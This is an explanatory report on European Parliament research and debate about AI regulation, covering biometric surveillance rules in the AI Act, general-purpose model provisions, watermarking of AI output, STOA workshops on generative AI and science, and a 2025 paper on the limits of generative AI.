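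The group that paid for the study already favoured a total ban, and its press release described an "alarming expansion" (Greens/EFA, 2021). The list of countries is useful whatever one thinks of a ban, because it shows that "post" searches, which the Commission's proposal did not prohibit, were the common practice. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, a guide by a network of digital rights groups, also criticised this omission, calling these uses "far more common" than live ones.

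Supporters of police use mostly defended three purposes: finding missing persons, preventing terrorism and locating suspects in major crimes. Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker highlights law enforcement benefits of AI applications, face biometrics* reports that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member, called in 2022 for a "positive approach" to the rules. That December, national governments adopted a position that EDRi warned could be a first step towards a legal basis for such surveillance.

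CCIA Europe's *Biometrics AI Explained* (2023), from a trade association of technology companies, called the aim of preventing mass surveillance commendable but objected that the Parliament had expanded the rules to cover useful, low-risk products, including some that use voice biometrics. CIPL, a data-policy think tank, argued that risk depends on how people use a biometric system, and that laws should regulate the use and not just the data. Wendehorst and Duller also started from use, but they concluded that the law should cover harmful uses even when the data identifies nobody, a conclusion industry disliked.

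In work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the law professor Lilian Edwards warned that the AI Act's partial ban might override stricter protections in some countries, because the Act was meant to harmonise national rules. The final text addresses much of this concern by letting member states pass stricter laws on remote identification.

### What the final Act permits

In June 2023 the Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a position that included a full ban on live biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The Parliament gave up the full ban in negotiations with the Council. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes a deal under discussion in which the Parliament would accept limited live identification in return for concessions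 elsewhere.

Under Article 5, police may use live biometric identification in public places only to search for missing persons and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. The last exception covers 16 types of offence, down from 32 in the proposal, and the maximum sentence must be at least four years instead of three. The ban applies only to law enforcement, so the Act doesn't include the wider ban on private use that the data protection authorities wanted.

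STOA's option of safeguards at EU level had more success. The proposal already required a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, except in emergencies. The final Act also requires police to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and, in an emergency, ask for approval within 24 hours. A member state must still pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions.

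The AI Act treats "post" identification much less strictly than live identification, since police can search recordings for many offences that would never justify a live search. It still classes post identification as high-risk, and Article 26 requires police to get approval within 48 hours when they search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, which is an ordinary reason to run a face search. Every search must have some link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, and police may not take a decision that harms someone on the basis of the match alone. The 2021 proposal had no such rules on approval.

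The boundary between real-time and later identification is also uncertain. The Act treats identification as "real-time" if it happens without significant delay, but does not specify how many minutes that is. Biometric Update reports that opponents have challenged a Hungarian law that permits live facial recognition at a banned Pride event. Attending a banned march is not one of the 16 offences for which the Act allows live identification, so identifying marchers live for that reason would break the Act. A later search of photographs would fall under the weaker rules.

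The two proposals for keeping the law up to date had mixed results. The Commission can add uses to the list of stand-alone high-risk systems under Article 7, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, but that power was already in the 2021 proposal and remains confined to the areas on the list. The 2024 Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibitions needs changing. This is the periodic review Wendehorst and Duller wanted, but the Commission cannot change the list itself, so the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes needed an amending law. Their proposed ban on total surveillance has no direct counterpart in the Act. The Act also has no separate section for "restricted" applications, although it contains several of the rules they had in mind for one.

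The 2026 omnibus left the biometric prohibitions in force but delayed the high-risk requirements. Parliament backed the delay that March, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. The delay affects shops that read customers' emotions, police forces that categorise passers-by and the Article 26 rules on searching recordings. Until December 2027, police searches of recordings depend mainly on national law and the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement. EDRi criticises the directive for lacking a clear prohibition on processing biometric data.

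## Briefings and events on generative AI after ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. EPRS published two short papers on the new tools in March 2023, and STOA commissioned neither. Cesluk-Grajewski (2023) outlined what the tools might do for industry, farming, health and education. *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023) discussed how to regulate them.

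### Models without an intended purpose

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by the purpose their makers intended. Software for sorting job applications was high-risk, while software for sorting holiday photos was not. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023) explains that a general-purpose system can have many uses, some harmless and some risky. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, can write a poem or assess a job applicant, and its makers cannot foresee every use customers will find.

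Madiega reported scientists' warnings that this left a loophole, because the law would regulate particular applications but not the models underneath them. For example, a small firm that rented access to a large model and built a recruitment tool on it would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, including those on training data, even though it had not trained the model and could not inspect the data. The company that trained the model would have had no such duties.

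The note set out four academic proposals for closing the gap, without choosing between them. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested creating a separate risk category for general-purpose systems and monitoring wider risks in a similar way to the Digital Services Act. Hacker, Engel and Mauer preferred to regulate the high-risk applications and extend the rules on reporting illegal content to AI output. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wanted rules that took account of open-source models and the many companies between a model and its final user. Engler and Renda proposed discouraging the use of rented models in high-risk systems and asking model makers to follow a voluntary code.

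The Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, so its work on general-purpose AI must have begun earlier. It proposed to impose some requirements on such systems later, through implementing acts, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023).

The Parliament took longer to decide. Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence* reports that its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, first proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. That would have made ChatGPT high-risk even when someone used it to write a birthday speech. According to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023), it was clear by mid-April 2023 that the law would cover powerful models, but not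 how. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reports that members postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April because of the new systems. The committees later approved a text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. In June, the full Parliament adopted a position that set requirements for the models themselves.

The final Act is closest to what Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed. It has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, which it treats as a systemic risk. It also provides for a voluntary code of practice, as Engler and Renda had suggested, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Because Madiega was only reporting other people's ideas, these similarities are not evidence that the note influenced anyone.

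### How watermarks work and fail

Madiega (2023) wrote another EPRS briefing that December, just after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. It covered watermarking, which hides a signal in AI output so that software can recognise it later. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking*, said that the Act's marking duties would probably require watermarks, but that existing techniques had "strong technical limitations".

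*SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that a watermark is a difference the generator deliberately adds as it produces content, unlike the accidental flaws that deepfake detectors look for. In *Watermarking Generative AI*, Vienne describes a common method for text. A language model writes one word at a time, and several words would usually fit. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words.

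The count then goes through a statistical test. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of *n* words has about *n*/2 green words, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. For 200 words, that means 100 green words, give or take seven, so a text with 130 almost certainly has a watermark. The same proportion in a 20-word text is 13 green words, which about 13% of ordinary passages reach by chance. This is one reason short texts are hard to mark. The French data protection authority, CNIL, explains more generally in *Digital watermark* that the more information a document contains, the easier it is to hide a mark in it, so videos and high-resolution photos are easier to mark than short texts.

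Paraphrasing a text replaces many of the green words and weakens the mark. The mark is also weak when a model has to reproduce a quotation or a legal definition, because it has little choice of words. People who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers may be able to switch the watermark off.

*How do you know if content is AI-created?*, an account of the briefing by the lawyer Whittaker, confuses the two kinds of error a detector can make. Its example of a false positive is a detector that mistakes AI content for human work, which is actually a false negative. A false positive is human work that the detector attributes to AI, and it could get an honest student accused of cheating. Whittaker also called the briefing a "useful overview", which is one of the few outside reactions to the Parliament's work on generative AI.

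Later research supports the briefing's caution. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found that only a minority of image generator providers watermarked their output adequately. The AI Act requires marking to be "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust", as far as technically feasible. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the accompanying code for general-purpose AI specifies which techniques meet these criteria.

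Experts produced two studies for the European Commission. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026) found that no technique was a complete solution. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) compared watermarks with alternatives such as metadata and logging. Metadata is a label stored with a file, and it is lost when the text is copied into another document. With logging, the provider keeps a record of what its model has written and checks suspect texts against it. Paraphrasing can defeat this check, and the provider has to store its users' output.

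In *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, Fernandez, Level and Furon disagree with the emphasis on robustness. They think the harder problems are how far to trust a detector's result and how to make different companies' systems work together. Compatibility matters a good deal for the AI Act because a platform would have to read marks from many companies.

### STOA's 2023 workshop and the network report

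STOA held a workshop on generative AI on 7 November 2023, a month before the political agreement on the AI Act. *Generative AI* (García Higuera, 2023) reports that STOA's vice-chair, Ivars Ijabs, opened the workshop by arguing that Europe had missed much of the previous technological revolution and needed to play an active part in this one. Professor Jan Hajič explained how the technology had progressed from single-task programs to systems that write whole texts. His panel also discussed whether speakers of smaller languages would get equally good tools.

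Yordanka Ivanova of the Commission explained how the Council and the Parliament disagreed. The Council wanted model providers to give users the information they needed to assess the risk of their own use. The Parliament wanted requirements for the models themselves, starting with their design. Ivanova thought the two institutions could reach a deal by the end of the year, which they did. García Higuera records no open disagreement among the speakers.

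The second panel, introduced by Ana García Robles of the Big Data Value Association, covered social and ethical effects. It called for investment in research and for legislators to require independent audits to protect people. The final Act requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but lets the makers do much of the evaluation themselves. The panel did not specify who should audit what, so it is hard to say how far the Act falls short of its recommendation.

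A month earlier, STOA had contributed a chapter to *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which connects STOA with similar offices in national parliaments. STOA printed some members' answers to five questions, without naming them or saying how many had replied. Asked what "generative artificial intelligence" brought to mind, one member answered "a fear of being trapped in a world of illusions". Members worried about mass-produced fake news and political messages tailored to each voter, but also thought AI could help people understand complicated policies. On jobs, one expected manual work to become "far more lucrative", while another thought lower-skilled jobs might still be the most at risk.

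Members also asked for practical training for themselves or their staff, so that they could try the tools rather than only read reports. STOA's recommendations were mostly about industrial policy. It wanted more computing power for European researchers, models that handle neglected languages, and European-built models to reduce dependence on foreign companies. It also supported ethical guidelines and a common legal framework.

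Much of the chapter repeats Madiega's March note almost word for word, including the four academic proposals, which appear under the heading "What are the lessons learned from TA [technology assessment]?" The chapter is therefore weak evidence of what STOA itself had learned. It also dates the Council's position to December 2021, a year too early. STOA claimed that its findings had "informed and fed into" members' work on the AI Act, but gave no example of a provision that the findings had changed.

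### Generative AI in science

The next workshop, on 29 April 2025, was about scientific research. Its official programme, the European Parliament's *Generative AI and scientific development* (2025), described a possible chain of events in which researchers use language models to write more papers than anyone can read. Their colleagues would come to depend on AI summaries, and journals on AI reviewers, until programs were mainly exchanging text with other programs.

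The European Science-Media Hub's *Generative AI in science* (2025) cited estimates that language models had helped write at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and that chatbots had substantially altered 17% of peer reviews. The second figure came from a study that tracked words such as "meticulous" in 146,000 reviews before and after ChatGPT's release. Sonia Contera, an Oxford physicist and one of the two keynote speakers, told the Hub that generative AI always produces "about 15% errors". Contera gave no source, and no single error rate could apply to every model and task.

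In the first panel, according to García Higuera's *Generative AI and scientific development* (2025), Maria Cristina Russo of the Commission described plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and Francesca Campolongo of the Commission's Joint Research Centre regretted that good European research produced too little innovation. (García Higuera gives the sum for AI "gigafactories" as €20 million, surely a slip for €20 billion.) The second panel was more worried about research integrity. *STOA Workshop Summary*, an analysis of the recording for STOA's later study, identified a fear that faster publication would leave less time for criticism and that scientific writing would become more uniform.

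Some of the speakers' remedies concerned science itself. Elizabeth Gadd, of a coalition for reforming research assessment, called for better ways to judge researchers. Contera blamed a system that rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish, which AI now makes easy to inflate. The Hub interviewed Contera and the other keynote speaker, Serge Belongie of the University of Copenhagen, and concluded from the interviews that publishers should require authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI rather than ban it. The Commission's guidelines were stricter about peer review, advising researchers not to use generative AI for it.

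### The paper on the limits of generative AI

In November 2025, STOA published its most sceptical paper on generative AI, *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?*, in which Kemp (2025) argued that the technology's main faults come from its basic design. A model learns a map of statistical relationships between tokens, the small pieces into which software divides text, images or music. The map has billions of adjustable numbers and almost no built-in assumptions about how the tokens relate, so the model can find very subtle patterns.

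The same flexibility causes the faults, in Kemp's view:

- The model can mistake chance patterns in its training data for real ones, and so produce plausible falsehoods or break the rules of logic and mathematics.
- It can give bizarre results on problems unlike its training data.
- It repeats biases in that data.
- It can't reliably explain its answers, because a printout of billions of numbers explains nothing to the person who is supposed to supervise it.
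- Training and running it takes a great deal of energy and other resources.

Optimists expected more data, more computing power and outside checks to fix these faults. Kemp sided with the pessimists, who thought progress on them was slowing. More data does not give a model explicit rules of logic or a built-in account of how the world works, and more computing power makes the last problem worse.

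Kemp therefore proposed "hybrid" systems that combine pattern-finding with explicit knowledge. Some would add symbolic rules for reasoning. Others would learn by acting in a real or simulated environment, build a compact model of the world to plan with, or copy the structure of human memory and reasoning. Kemp also favoured AI built for specific fields, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The EU's €700 million GenAI4EU programme mostly paid for applying generative AI, and Kemp wanted the next long-term budget to support these alternatives from research to products.

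A year later, the prediction about limits looks wrong. The evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) also describe significant gains in reasoning and planning.

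Kemp's argument has aged worst in logic and mathematics. In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI's refutation included a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that one of the company's models found the core of another refutation with no human input. This also counts against the claim about unfamiliar problems, since the answer could not have been in the training data. Belongie had told the Hub in 2025 that fully automated discovery was "still science fiction".

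A proof checker can reject a false step in a proof, but no program can do the same for every claim in a history essay, so plausible falsehoods are still a problem where no such check exists. In July 2026 Julia Priess-Buchheit of Kiel University, the coordinator of STOA's new study on AI in science, still warned of "convincing errors" and obscured sources. The lack of explanation also remains a problem, though it matters less when people can inspect the result itself, as they can check a proof line by line without knowing how the model produced it. None of these results is relevant to the problem of bias.

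Kemp was right about resources. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI now uses about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. A shortage of these chips has raised the prices of phones and computers.

The case for hybrids has partly held up. A proof checker is a set of explicit logical rules, so using one with a generative model is close to what Kemp had in mind, but generative AI supplied the ideas. The argument that hybrids could give Europe an advantage was weak from the start, because several of the leading examples came from IBM, Meta and Google's DeepMind.

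### Short papers and the return of the full study

These workshops and papers are a much weaker basis for legislation than the deepfake study of 2021. Van Huijstee and colleagues assessed options that targeted laws the Parliament was then debating, as Boucher announced, so a member could draft an amendment from one of them. The 2023 call for independent audits was one line in a staff member's account of a discussion. Kemp's funding proposal was a few sentences long and didn't give costs or compare other uses of the money. Such recommendations can put a subject on members' agenda but give them little help in choosing between measures.

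Briefings and events are quicker to produce than full studies, and speed had become more important. The Austrian contributors to the 2023 network report thought technology assessment had to be "even faster than before". At the April 2025 workshop, STOA announced a full study of generative AI and open science. The panel was due to hear the results on 9 July 2026, more than 14 months later.

That study, *Open Science and the Effects of Generative AI in Scientific Exchange*, combines foresight with an analysis of risks and policy. It identifies five priority risks, including unequal access to the research system. Priess-Buchheit considers this the biggest gap, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Shaping the future of open science in Europe* (2026). AI can translate and summarise papers for everyone, but researchers also need the skills and infrastructure to check them, and these may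 be concentrated in a few places. The study calls for the origins of AI-assisted work to be traceable, so that other researchers can see how someone reached a result. STOA planned to publish the study in August 2026.

STOA's other work on generative AI in 2026 consisted mainly of events. A workshop on 9 June covered AI tools that could help citizens take part in EU policymaking (European Science-Media Hub, *Civic AI*, 2026). Priess-Buchheit spoke about AI at a workshop on research integrity the next day (European Parliament, *The future of European research*). The European Science-Media Hub's summer school ended with a panel on what EU rules on AI mean for journalism and disinformation (European Science-Media Hub, *ESMH Summer School 2026*, 2026).

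The newer briefings on synthetic media came from the Members' Research Service. *Children and deepfakes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) called for better teaching about generative AI and noted that the EU had no indicators for monitoring children's online use. *Women in the age of AI-enabled disinformation* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) described how authoritarian governments use false content to undermine women in opposition politics. In July 2026, the same service covered employment in *The debate on AI and jobs* (Pape, 2026), which explained that estimates depend on how many of a job's tasks AI could automate.

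Of all this research, a policy department study has the clearest documented use. The European Parliament's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) found that the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining did not fit the way companies train AI. It called for a standard way for authors to opt out, more transparency and fair licensing. The legal affairs committee, which had requested the study, named it among the sources for its own report, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The full Parliament voted for new rules on 10 March 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026).
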